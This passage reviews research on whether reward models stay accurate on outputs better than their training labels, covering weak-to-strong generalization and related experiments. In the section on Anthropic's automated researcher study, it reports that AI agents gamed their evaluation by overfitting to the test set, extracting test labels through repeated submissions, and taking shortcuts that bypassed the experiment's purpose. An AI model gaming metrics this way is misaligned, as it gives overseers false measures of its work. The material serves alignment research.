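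Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two outputs of a pair are in quality. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of clearly different pairs correctly and 60% of close ones. If 70% of the weak pairs are clearly different but only 20% of the strong ones are, its accuracy falls from 81% on the weak pairs to 66% on the strong ones, even though it is equally good at each kind of pair in both sets. To match pairs, the auditor can have several experts judge each one and compare weak and strong pairs whose votes split in the same proportion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% share of the votes corresponds to a quality gap of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points, and a 90% share to 2.2 points. Asking one expert whether an output is slightly or clearly better costs less but is less precise. Both methods match pairs by how visible the difference is to experts, which may not reflect its importance. For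 example, a missing lock can be the most important difference between two programs and still be hard to see.

### Harder questions and better answers

Most published tests of this general kind change the question, whereas the test above uses better answers to the same question. In the ticket seller example, a reward model that prefers programs that run to programs that crash might next be tested on a harder task, selling seats in groups with refunds and a waiting list. It has to recognise a crash in longer and less familiar code, but the standard it learned still applies. The program with the lock is a better answer to the original question, so the reward model has to judge mostly familiar code by a new standard.

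Studies of easy-to-hard generalization train on correct labels for easy questions and test on hard ones. Their training sets normally include fully correct answers, so the labels already cover the highest level of quality. When a policy outgrows its reward model's labels, the training data has no answers as good as the policy's. Good results on harder questions are therefore encouraging, but they don't directly show whether a reward model can rank answers better than any it was trained on.

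A policy runs into both problems as it improves. Once it solves nearly all the easy prompts, its outputs on them score about the same and further training on them helps little, so the team adds harder prompts. A full test therefore needs both old and new prompts, with pairs of weak outputs and pairs of strong outputs for each.

#### Harder questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data can provide:

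supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The supervision gap recovered is the share of the accuracy gained from training on hard questions that a model also gains from training on easy ones, with accuracy always measured on hard questions. If the untrained model gets 50%, hard data raises that to 60% and easy data to 57%, the supervision gap recovered is 70%. Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and usually found values between 70% and 100%. For their main results, they left the model's weights unchanged and put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones.

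Most of these models answered questions rather than scoring other models' answers, but one method comes close to a reward model. It used a linear layer on top of the frozen language model to score each answer choice, and took the highest-scoring choice as the answer. If hard questions are assumed to be mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, training this way on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. This is a good reason for a team choosing which *questions* to label to pick easy ones, but it doesn't support labelling only poor *answers*, because the easy questions came with right answers.

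The results also weakened as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level science questions, the supervision gap recovered was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade. A team that had tested only the smaller difficulty gap would have overestimated the results for the larger one. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, which would make generalization look better than it is.

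In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained both the policy and the reward model only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Their main reward models score each step of a solution, not just its final answer. They tested these models on levels 4 and 5, using them either to choose among sampled solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

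Reinforcement learning gave small gains. With one training set, the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, and with another from 14.9% to 16.0%. The test set has about 262 hard problems, so these gains amount to about seven and three more problems solved. Much of the first gain did not depend on scoring hard problems, since a policy trained only on easy questions, with a reward only for correct final answers, reached 14.1%. With an iterative form of DPO, accuracy on hard problems was 16.0% after training on easy questions only, but 10.7% when training also used the reward model on hard questions.

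Selecting among samples worked better. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter policy and reward model on introductory programming exercises, then tested them on 300 interview-level problems. A single sample solved 10 problems (3.3%), while the reward model's choice from 16 samples solved 32 (10.7%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter policy on MATH, the closest these experiments come to testing a policy stronger than its reward model. But the reward models still had to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, as they had on the easy problems, so the results don't show whether they could tell a correct program from an excellent one.

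#### Better answers

Clymer and colleagues included 69 shifts. Six go from easy questions to hard ones, and three go from poor answers to better ones. In one of those three, each training pair contains a program with one bug and a program with four or more. The reward model then has to rank pairs of better programs.

For a few of the hardest shifts, we can roughly estimate plain accuracy from the published figures. The paper reports each method's differential elicitation, which is its accuracy minus the predictability baseline's accuracy, divided by the best accuracy achieved by training on the new data. It reports the same figure for random guessing, which is right half the time. Subtracting the guessing figure from a method's figure and multiplying by the best achievable accuracy therefore gives how many points the method's accuracy is above or below 50%. The results below are for LLaMA-30B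 with ordinary fine-tuning and assume that the best achievable accuracy is between 80% and 100%.

| Shift | What changes | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard general instructions | The question | 76–83% |
| Easy to hard programming problems | The question | 68–72% |
| Low-quality to high-quality responses | The answer | 21–27% |
| Shorter response better to longer response better | A misleading cue | Below 10% |

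Accuracy in the third row is well below chance. The reward model had learned something that separated bad responses from worse ones but tended to favor the worse of two good ones. A method that read the preference from the model's internal activations was somewhat more accurate, but still below chance.

The predictability baseline offers a possible explanation. By the same conversion, the better of two high-quality responses was more predictable to the pretrained model in only 12% to 20% of pairs. Across all the shifts, fine-tuned reward models chose the more predictable response in 70% of test pairs, but the right one in only 66%. If reward models generally favor predictable text, they will tend to underrate the upper tail, because outputs like the locked program are rare under the starting policy and so tend to be unpredictable. The evidence for this is mixed, since the reward models were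 only slightly more likely to make the same mistakes as the baseline when predictability was a more reliable guide to the right response in the training data.

One bad result doesn't establish that reward models fail on better answers in general. Clymer and colleagues selected this shift for their benchmark because models generalized poorly on it, and they left out the other two quality shifts. The models are also from 2023, and the responses in these pairs may differ in ways other than quality. But the result shows that a reward model can rank pairs of better answers less accurately than chance, even when results on easy-to-hard tests with similar instructions are good.

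The 69 shifts suggest that a reward model can do well on a test that looks demanding without having learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. A reward model trained on Python problems ranked answers to American history questions with 84% or 90% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). Clymer and colleagues call such shifts extreme because the two datasets have little in common. They also built probing shifts to expose particular mistakes. When the instruction asked for a *wrong* answer, a reward model trained on Python preferred the requested wrong answer only 42% of the time. A reward model trained on maths did no better than chance when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying the instruction. These models had evidently learned to prefer text that looks like a normal, helpful answer, which is enough to do well on history questions. Larger models did better on the extreme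 shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones.

Auditors can run the test on a smaller model first. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.74. It is unknown whether this holds over a larger difference in size.

### Extrapolating from poor players

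Brown and colleagues designed T-REX to try to learn, from a ranked list of poor performances, a reward that would stay accurate for play better than the best labelled example. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 complete games by an agent at successive stages of its training, all far from expert play, and ranked them by their real scores. They then trained a neural network, with the score display hidden from it, to give each moment of play a reward, so that the rewards over a stretch of a better game added up to more than those over a stretch of a worse one. Finally, they trained a new agent on the learned reward and measured its real score.

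They also checked the learned reward directly by comparing its predictions with the real scores of games much better than any of the 12. This was effectively a test on games held out by quality, though they didn't call it that.

| Game | Best of the 12 games | New agent | Learned reward on better games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Accurate |
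| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poor |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poor |

The new agent beat the best example in seven games, but the learned reward extrapolated well in only five. The largest improvement was in Q*bert, despite a poor learned reward. The agent found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened to earn real points and never occurred in the 12 example games. So a policy can improve under a reward model that fails the ranking test. The agent scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three training runs.

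In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won. A plausible reason is that among bad players, the better ones lose more slowly. Longer games would then indicate better play within the labelled range but not beyond it, since a strong player wins quickly. A reward model for code could make a similar mistake if the short programs in its training data were incomplete and it learned from them that longer programs are better.

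The nature of the games probably contributed to the five successes. Better play in Breakout or Enduro mostly means doing more of what mediocre players already do, such as breaking bricks or passing cars. For most games, Brown and colleagues also chose training pairs in which the stretch from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game, which helped by encouraging rewards that increase as a game progresses. Ranked examples can support extrapolation along a quality they already vary in, but a set of programs without locks provides no such variation in locking, however large the set is.

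### Accuracy when the generator is stronger

Zhang and colleagues found the lower accuracy on a stronger model's pairs in an experiment with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from each prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria a response met. The response's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. GPT-4.1 also judged which of two responses was better, and accuracy is how often the rubric scores agreed with that judgement on 1,000 prompts.

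The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base and on 40.3% of pairs from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Ties are common among good responses. In one of their medical examples, two responses each identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, called it an emergency, and got 18 points out of 20.

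Ties alone could account for the drop. Suppose a rubric agrees with the judge on 74% of the pairs it scores differently. It would agree on about 66% of all pairs if 10% were tied, and on about 40% if 45% were tied. The published accuracies don't separate ties from reversed rankings, which do more harm in training.

The stronger model's pairs may also be closer in quality, and the judge may be less consistent on them. More fundamentally, GPT-4.1 wrote these initial rubrics from the prompts alone, so they weren't fitted to either model's responses. The 26-point drop therefore can't measure how well a learned reward model extrapolates from weak outputs to strong ones. It better supports including the second reward model in the test, because it shows how much accuracy can fall on better outputs even without a shift between training and test data.

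Revising the rubrics recovered part of the lost accuracy. After GPT-4.1 revised them by comparing four pairs of responses from a much stronger model, accuracy rose 9 points to 49.2% on the stronger generator's pairs and 3 points to 68.9% on the weaker generator's. Some of the initial errors therefore came from missing criteria. In the medical example, the revised rubric added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of the two responses met.

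### Reading a pass and a fail

The weak-only reward model passes if it ranks matched strong pairs about as well as the model trained on both weak and strong pairs, and clearly better than the length, style and predictability baselines. It does not pass if both reward models are close to chance, even though their accuracy is similar. In that case, the first things to check are whether the experts agree with one another and whether the pairs are too close in quality to rank.

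If the weak-only model does badly and the comparison model does well, the problem is missing labels, and collecting labels on better outputs should help. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that a cue's relationship to quality has reversed, as it did for length in the short-to-long experiment. The new labels should then include many pairs in which the cue and true quality disagree. Failing this test doesn't prove that training with the reward model would make the policy worse. Q*bert is a counterexample, and in language models too, ranking accuracy only loosely predicts the outcome of training.

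Passing the test is also weak evidence against rare faults. If 1,000 test outputs contain no example of a particular exploit, it could still make up as much as 0.3% of the generator's outputs, and hard optimization would make it far more common if it gets the highest scores. Clymer and colleagues likewise caution about their own results that a reward model used for training has to generalize well in the worst case, not only on average. Unlike the policy, the strong generator in the test was not trained to raise this reward model's scores.

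Finally, passing the test only shows that the reward model works across the quality gap the auditor tested. Using several generators of increasing strength shows whether accuracy declines across that gap, but not where it would fall beyond the strongest generator. Once experts prefer the policy's outputs to that generator's, the auditor needs to repeat the test with a stronger generator and new labels.

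## What weak-to-strong experiments found about reward models

The test on stronger outputs only works if experts can label those outputs correctly. In weak-to-strong experiments, every label comes from a judge that is worse at the task than the reward model could become. If the reward model still ends up more accurate than its judge, mediocre labels can be more useful than their accuracy suggests. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this design in 2023 and got disappointing results for reward models. Later results are better but uneven.

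### Three models and one ratio

A small language model, called the weak supervisor, takes the labeler's place. Researchers train it on correct labels from one half of a dataset and then have it label the other half. A larger model, the strong student, learns only from the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the larger model learns from the correct labels, and its accuracy is called the strong ceiling. For reward models, each label is the probability that one output is better than another, calculated from the supervisor's scores for the two outputs using the Bradley–Terry formula.

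The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

with all three accuracies measured against correct labels on a test set. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling 75%, PGR is 5/15, or 0.33. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1. Even at 1, the student in this example would still misjudge a quarter of the pairs.

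PGR becomes erratic when the ceiling's score is close to the supervisor's. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%, for a PGR of 15.4. The test set had 1,222 pairs, so the ceiling got about one more pair right than the supervisor, and the student got about 15 more right than the supervisor. A student that got two fewer pairs right than the supervisor would have had a PGR of about −2.

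The same problem affects less extreme gaps. If the student and supervisor disagree on a fifth of 1,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. PGR then has a margin of error of about 0.2 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 15 points, but if the gap is 3 points, the margin is 0.9 and PGR is almost uninformative. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

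### OpenAI's experiments in 2023

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to binary classification, chess puzzles where the model has to find the best move, and the human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In the reward-modelling task, the output the human labeler chose counts as correct.

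| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of intermediate supervisors | Other method that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Small gains | Confidence loss, from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Large gains | None reported |
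| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | None | Generative fine-tuning, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The reward-modelling gains were tiny in absolute terms. The supervisors agreed with people's choices on a little over 60% of pairs, and the best ceiling models agreed on a little over 70%, so a PGR of 0.1 equals about one percentage point of accuracy.

Intermediate supervisors split one large gap in model size into several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the student. This suits chess, where PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones. On the reward-modelling data, PGR was low even for small gaps, so there was little to gain from using intermediate supervisors.

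The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor by training it on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, after rounding the student's answer to a definite choice. Suppose the supervisor gives output A a 60% chance of being better, while the student firmly prefers B. If the student's answer has a weight of 0.75, the target for A is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0, or 15%, so training pushes the student towards B despite the label. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but otherwise it entrenches the student's mistakes. Burns and colleagues got the jump to nearly 0.8 on language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, so it isn't a result about reward models. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training.

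Generative fine-tuning needs no preference labels. Before training the student on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of every response in the comparison data, without using the labels that showed which ones people had preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the higher PGR doesn't come from giving only the student extra training. However, some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, and could have taught the student what good responses look like. A team could try the same step on unlabelled outputs from its current policy, but this experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

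#### Why reward modelling did worse

Burns and colleagues list the difference between their language and reward-modelling results as an open question. Their experiments do point to two contributing causes.

One possible explanation for the weaker results on reward modeling is that the pretrained model may not have a ready-made representation of what ChatGPT's labelers preferred. Many of the language datasets test familiar distinctions that are common in pretraining text, such as whether a review is positive, whereas the labelers' preferences mix accuracy, tone, length and OpenAI's instructions to them. The gain from generative fine-tuning fits this explanation, since the extra training made the student more familiar with the material without revealing any preferences.

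The other is that the student learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling data rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training pairs once. Stopping when accuracy peaked added about 0.05 to PGR, and combining this with generative fine-tuning brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, comparable to the other two tasks. Burns and colleagues call this early stopping cheating because they used correct test labels to choose when to stop. A team with a few hundred trustworthy labels could use those to choose the stopping point legitimately, though less precisely.

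How much a student imitates its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. Burns and colleagues built sets of labels with the same share of errors but different patterns, such as random errors or errors on the longest prompts, and PGR varied enormously. A student can average out random errors because nothing in the input predicts them, but it can learn a pattern such as mislabeling long prompts within a fraction of an epoch. In the most extreme version, they made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by writing it into each prompt. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

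These results may be too optimistic when applied to human labelers. Language models learn from so much human writing that they can probably predict a labeler's tendency to overrate confident prose more easily than a small model's odd errors. Burns and colleagues make the same point about future models and say it may inflate their results.

### Repeating the design with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama 3 outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The group's attempts to widen the margin mostly failed.

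The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on a t-test). The benefit also appears small for models of these sizes in Burns and colleagues' own curves. Two rounds of relabeling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels gave no consistent improvement. Neither did penalizing uncertain predictions or training only on examples where the student was unsure. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used them to predict the answers, to relabel the data or to discard the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious. These methods did worse overall than leaving the labels unchanged, though not on every dataset.

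EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, which would explain why so many different ideas failed. One pair of models can't establish this, and the later results on preference data suggest that plain training sometimes leaves much of the model's knowledge unrecovered.

Le and colleagues trained reward models on six preference datasets with two pairs of models. In one pair, a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and in the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen supervised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. On test pairs from the same dataset, the Llama students beat their supervisors in all six cases, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, with PGRs from 0.32 to 1.46. The Qwen students beat theirs in only three. The Llama results are far better than the PGR of 0.1 from 2023, but the gap between supervisor and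 ceiling was never more than 5.3 points, which makes the PGRs imprecise.

Compared with plain training, the confidence loss raised accuracy in six of the twelve cases and lowered it in the other six.

Le and colleagues got more reliable results with a different addition, called ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal states drift from those of a frozen copy of the original pretrained model. It beat plain training in eleven cases and tied in one. On average, students scored 1.0 point below their ceilings with plain training and 0.1 above with ANCHOR, which took about 14% more training time. Results were less consistent on datasets other than the one used for training. When the Llama reward models picked the best of four responses, those trained with ANCHOR were correct 2.2 percentage points more often, averaged over three training datasets. Neither Le and colleagues nor Burns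 and colleagues did reinforcement learning against their reward models.

### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much stronger result on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The models learned from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of chat preferences, and were tested on pairs from those sets and from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

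Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each with its own computing environment and a different, deliberately vague research direction. They proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

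The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the two researchers spent their week adjusting known methods, whereas the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. The 0.23 is therefore a good baseline for existing methods but a poor estimate of what people could achieve. The starting directions also affected the agents' results. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own labels, and reached a little under three times the baseline.

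#### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, reached 0.78, and the researchers later tried it on a production model. It assumes that the supervisor's reliability varies from pair to pair, and uses the strong model's own judgments to estimate when the supervisor's label is correct.

1. Before any training, prompt the strong model to say which of two responses is better. Do this with several differently worded prompts and with the responses in both orders, and record how strongly it leans towards A each time.
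2. For each pair, note the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Fit a formula that predicts from these features how often the supervisor says "A" when A really is better, and how often when it isn't. Nobody supplies the right answers. The fit looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, given the strong model's leanings.
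4. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule into a corrected probability for each pair, and soften it where the evidence is uncertain.
5. Train the student on the corrected labels. Then use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, correct the labels again and retrain. Do this twice.

The fourth step does the important work. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is poor on pairs like this one, picking B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is, the corrected probability for A is

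0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

and the label flips to A. If those rates were 90% and 10%, it would be 21%, and the supervisor's choice would stand.

The method is limited by the quality of the strong model's initial predictions. If these are all close to 50%, the corrected labels are roughly the supervisor's own. If they are confidently wrong in the same direction, the procedure may estimate that the supervisor is unreliable and change correct labels.

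Simpler methods also did well. One trains for two epochs on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then for three epochs on all the labels at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68, nearly three times the researchers' figure. Burns and colleagues had found that training only on the most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate, so returning to the full set may be why this method did well.

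#### Maths, code and a production model

A method found by searching on one dataset may fit only that dataset. To check this, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct, changing only the hyperparameters. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results. The best method got a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned figure. The runner-up got 0.75 on maths but did worse than the weak supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the runner-up relies heavily on what the strong model can judge without training, and this model was much worse at judging code than maths.

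Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. The method failed at the first step because the model's own preferences between pairs of real production responses were too weak to correct many labels. They think better questioning might have helped, since they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first.

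Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' "most effective" method, but according to the research post, the method tested was the one with a PGR of 0.78. So nobody has yet reported how the method that reached 0.97 performs on a production model.

#### Unlimited scoring and shortcuts

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Each score gave them a little information about the test labels, so they could gradually tune their methods to the test set. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, built the next version on the best-scoring seed, and repeated the process. If a method has a true PGR of 0.80 and its measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 submissions would score about 0.93 on average.

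Agents also extracted test labels by changing their answer on only one pair and seeing whether PGR went up or down, which revealed the right answer. They did this only for the five pairs they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued.

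On maths and code, the agents found ways to get the answers without using either language model's judgement. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent told the student to pick it. In code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of those models was usually right, although the researchers had mixed programs from several models to prevent such shortcuts. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

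Running a program is normally a good way to judge it, but here it counts as cheating because the experiment was meant to measure how much a student can learn from a weak judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers also ran the search on chat because they had found that task harder to game, and overfitting to chat test pairs is a difficult way to explain the 0.94 on maths. Still, the 0.97 is likely somewhat inflated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assigns people the job of judging whether agents have gamed a metric and whether their results generalise, and Anthropic's experiment shows why it is hard to do without those checks.

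### Knowledge in the model or quirks of the test

The optimistic reading of these experiments is that weak labels only have to point the strong model to knowledge it already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account along these lines. Much of the evidence fits this reading. Students score higher when they stay close to their pretrained state, as with ANCHOR, and when they learn the material without labels, as with generative fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, including on the reward-modelling data, even though larger models have more capacity to copy them.

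One objection is that the pretraining data may have contained the answers or similar discussions. Burns and colleagues tested this with images by training a vision model on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The vision model's pretraining had included no category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. So a student can draw on knowledge that its pretraining never stated explicitly, at least when classifying photographs.

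A sceptic could say that each gain belongs to a particular combination of models and data. Intermediate supervisors helped with chess and did nothing for reward models. The confidence loss was dramatically successful on GPT-4 but helped only half the time on preference data. Plain training on the same six preference datasets worked every time with Llama and half the time with Qwen. A method that did well on chat and maths made a student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues themselves say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the datasets and models they worked with.

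I think both readings are largely right, because a method that draws on the strong model's knowledge will fail wherever that knowledge is missing or hard to reach. The code and Sonnet results look like such failures. But the two readings don't explain everything. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen and Llama ceilings were within 1.4 points of each other on every dataset, which suggests that the two students had about equal knowledge. Yet with plain training, the Qwen student gained less from its supervisor's labels than the Llama student gained from its own supervisor's labels. The Qwen supervisor was usually closer to the ceiling, which left less room to improve, but on HelpSteer3 it was 3.5 points below the ceiling and the student still ended up 3.1 points below the supervisor.

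A team therefore can't choose a weak-to-strong method from the published PGRs. EleutherAI concludes that anyone relying on weak labels still needs a validation set with better labels than the training set. For a reward model, a few hundred pairs that experts have judged carefully would be enough to start. Before training anything, the team can have the pretrained model compare each pair in both orders, letting it reason before answering. If the model is right only slightly more than half the time, it has little relevant knowledge for a method like EM Posterior to draw on.

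Trusted labels can also be used in training. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels. Fitting only a linear layer on top of the pretrained model gave 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first and then fitting the linear layer on correct ones gave 78%. The weak labels had changed the model's internal representation so that a linear layer could find the right distinction more accurately. Burns and colleagues didn't report how few correct labels would be enough, or whether the same method works for reward models, but it would be easy to try.

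## Why results on wrong labels do not settle the case of missing labels

The supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments often give wrong labels, but they label the same kinds of outputs that appear in the test. When a policy becomes better than anything its labelers judged, the reward model has to score outputs of a quality that nobody has labelled. Success with wrong labels is relevant to that problem only if the students beat their supervisors for reasons that still apply to outputs better than any that were labelled.

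### Four combinations of labels and outputs

| | Test outputs inside the labelled quality range | Test outputs above it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Ordinary validation on held-out pairs | The held-out-by-quality test and, more loosely, easy-to-hard tests |
| Faulty labels | Standard weak-to-strong experiments | A policy late in training |

Easy-to-hard tests fit the top right cell only loosely, because their labelled answers are already fully correct.

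A policy that has just become better than anything its labelers judged is in the top right cell. The labelers correctly chose programs that ran over programs that crashed, and have labeled nothing better. When the team asks them to judge newer programs, they start to make mistakes, for example on the scheme that replaces the lock and depends on the order of memory writes. These mistakes make the labels less reliable. Meanwhile the policy keeps improving and its outputs become less familiar, so it moves into the bottom right cell.

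Even combined, results from the other cells don't predict the result in that one. Suppose the labelers slightly overrate tidy comments. When one program runs and the other crashes, they pick the running one 97% of the time if it has the tidier comments, and 92% of the time if the crashing one does. A reward model that fits these choices gives 3 points for running and half a point for tidy comments. It ranks every labelled pair correctly, because the running program always scores at least 2.5 points higher. This is a complete success by the standards of a weak-to-strong experiment, since the reward model has corrected all of its labelers' mistakes.

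The reward model now has to compare the program with locks to a plain one with tidier comments. Both run, and no label covers locks, so the half point for comments puts the plain program first. With correct labels the two would have tied. The labelling error did no harm within the labelled range, but it determines the ranking above that range.

### Labels that spread to neighbouring examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes pseudolabel correction, in which a student overrules its supervisor's wrong labels, from coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled. Coverage expansion is closer to the problem of missing labels.

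Their explanation for both relies on neighbours, meaning examples that resemble each other, such as paraphrases of one sentence or inputs that the student represents similarly. It requires that wrongly labelled and unlabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours with the same true answer, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label will then give the same wrong answer to the neighbours, contradicting their correct labels, so copying the mistake makes it fit its training data worse.

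The first condition is called expansion. Take any sizeable set of wrongly labelled examples that makes up a share u of all the wrongly labelled ones. Its neighbours must make up more than c·u of the correctly labelled ones, for some constant c. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share α of the examples, and the student copies a share u of those mistakes. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and a student that always treats neighbours alike, the share of labels the student disagrees with is at least

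α(1 − u) + (1 − α)·c·u

The first term counts the wrong labels the student overrules, and the second counts the correct labels it contradicts. With α = 20% and c = 0.5, a student that is always right disagrees with 20% of the labels, while one that copies every mistake disagrees with at least 40%, so training favours the correct student. With c = 0.1, the student that copies every mistake might disagree with only 8%, and training could favour it. The break-even value of c is α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 when α = 20%.

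The student's representation determines which examples count as neighbours. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving weight to those two words, but it can then only guess on the other reviews. A linear layer on a pretrained sentence model, trained on the same labels, is more accurate than the supervisor's keyword rules on the labelled reviews and does reasonably well on the unlabelled ones.

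For these conditions to hold above the labelled range in the seat-selling example, the comparison between a locked and a plain program would need a correctly labelled comparison close to it. If the pretrained model represents both crashing code and unlocked code as careless, the crash-or-run pairs may be close enough, and their labels could spread to the comparison between locked and plain programs. If the model mainly represents whether a program runs, that comparison has no labelled neighbours and c is zero.

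Similarity to labelled examples can also mislead a student model. In the Pong experiment by Brown and colleagues, longer games were a sign of better play among weak players but not among strong ones. A student that gives similar games similar verdicts will then extend the weak players' rule to strong players, where it fails. The theory also links unlabelled examples directly to labelled ones, so it may apply to programs slightly better than the best labelled one and still miss those that are far better, because they may have no labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues show that expansion can in principle be checked from a finite sample, but their definition groups examples by their true labels, so checking it in the upper tail requires the missing labels.

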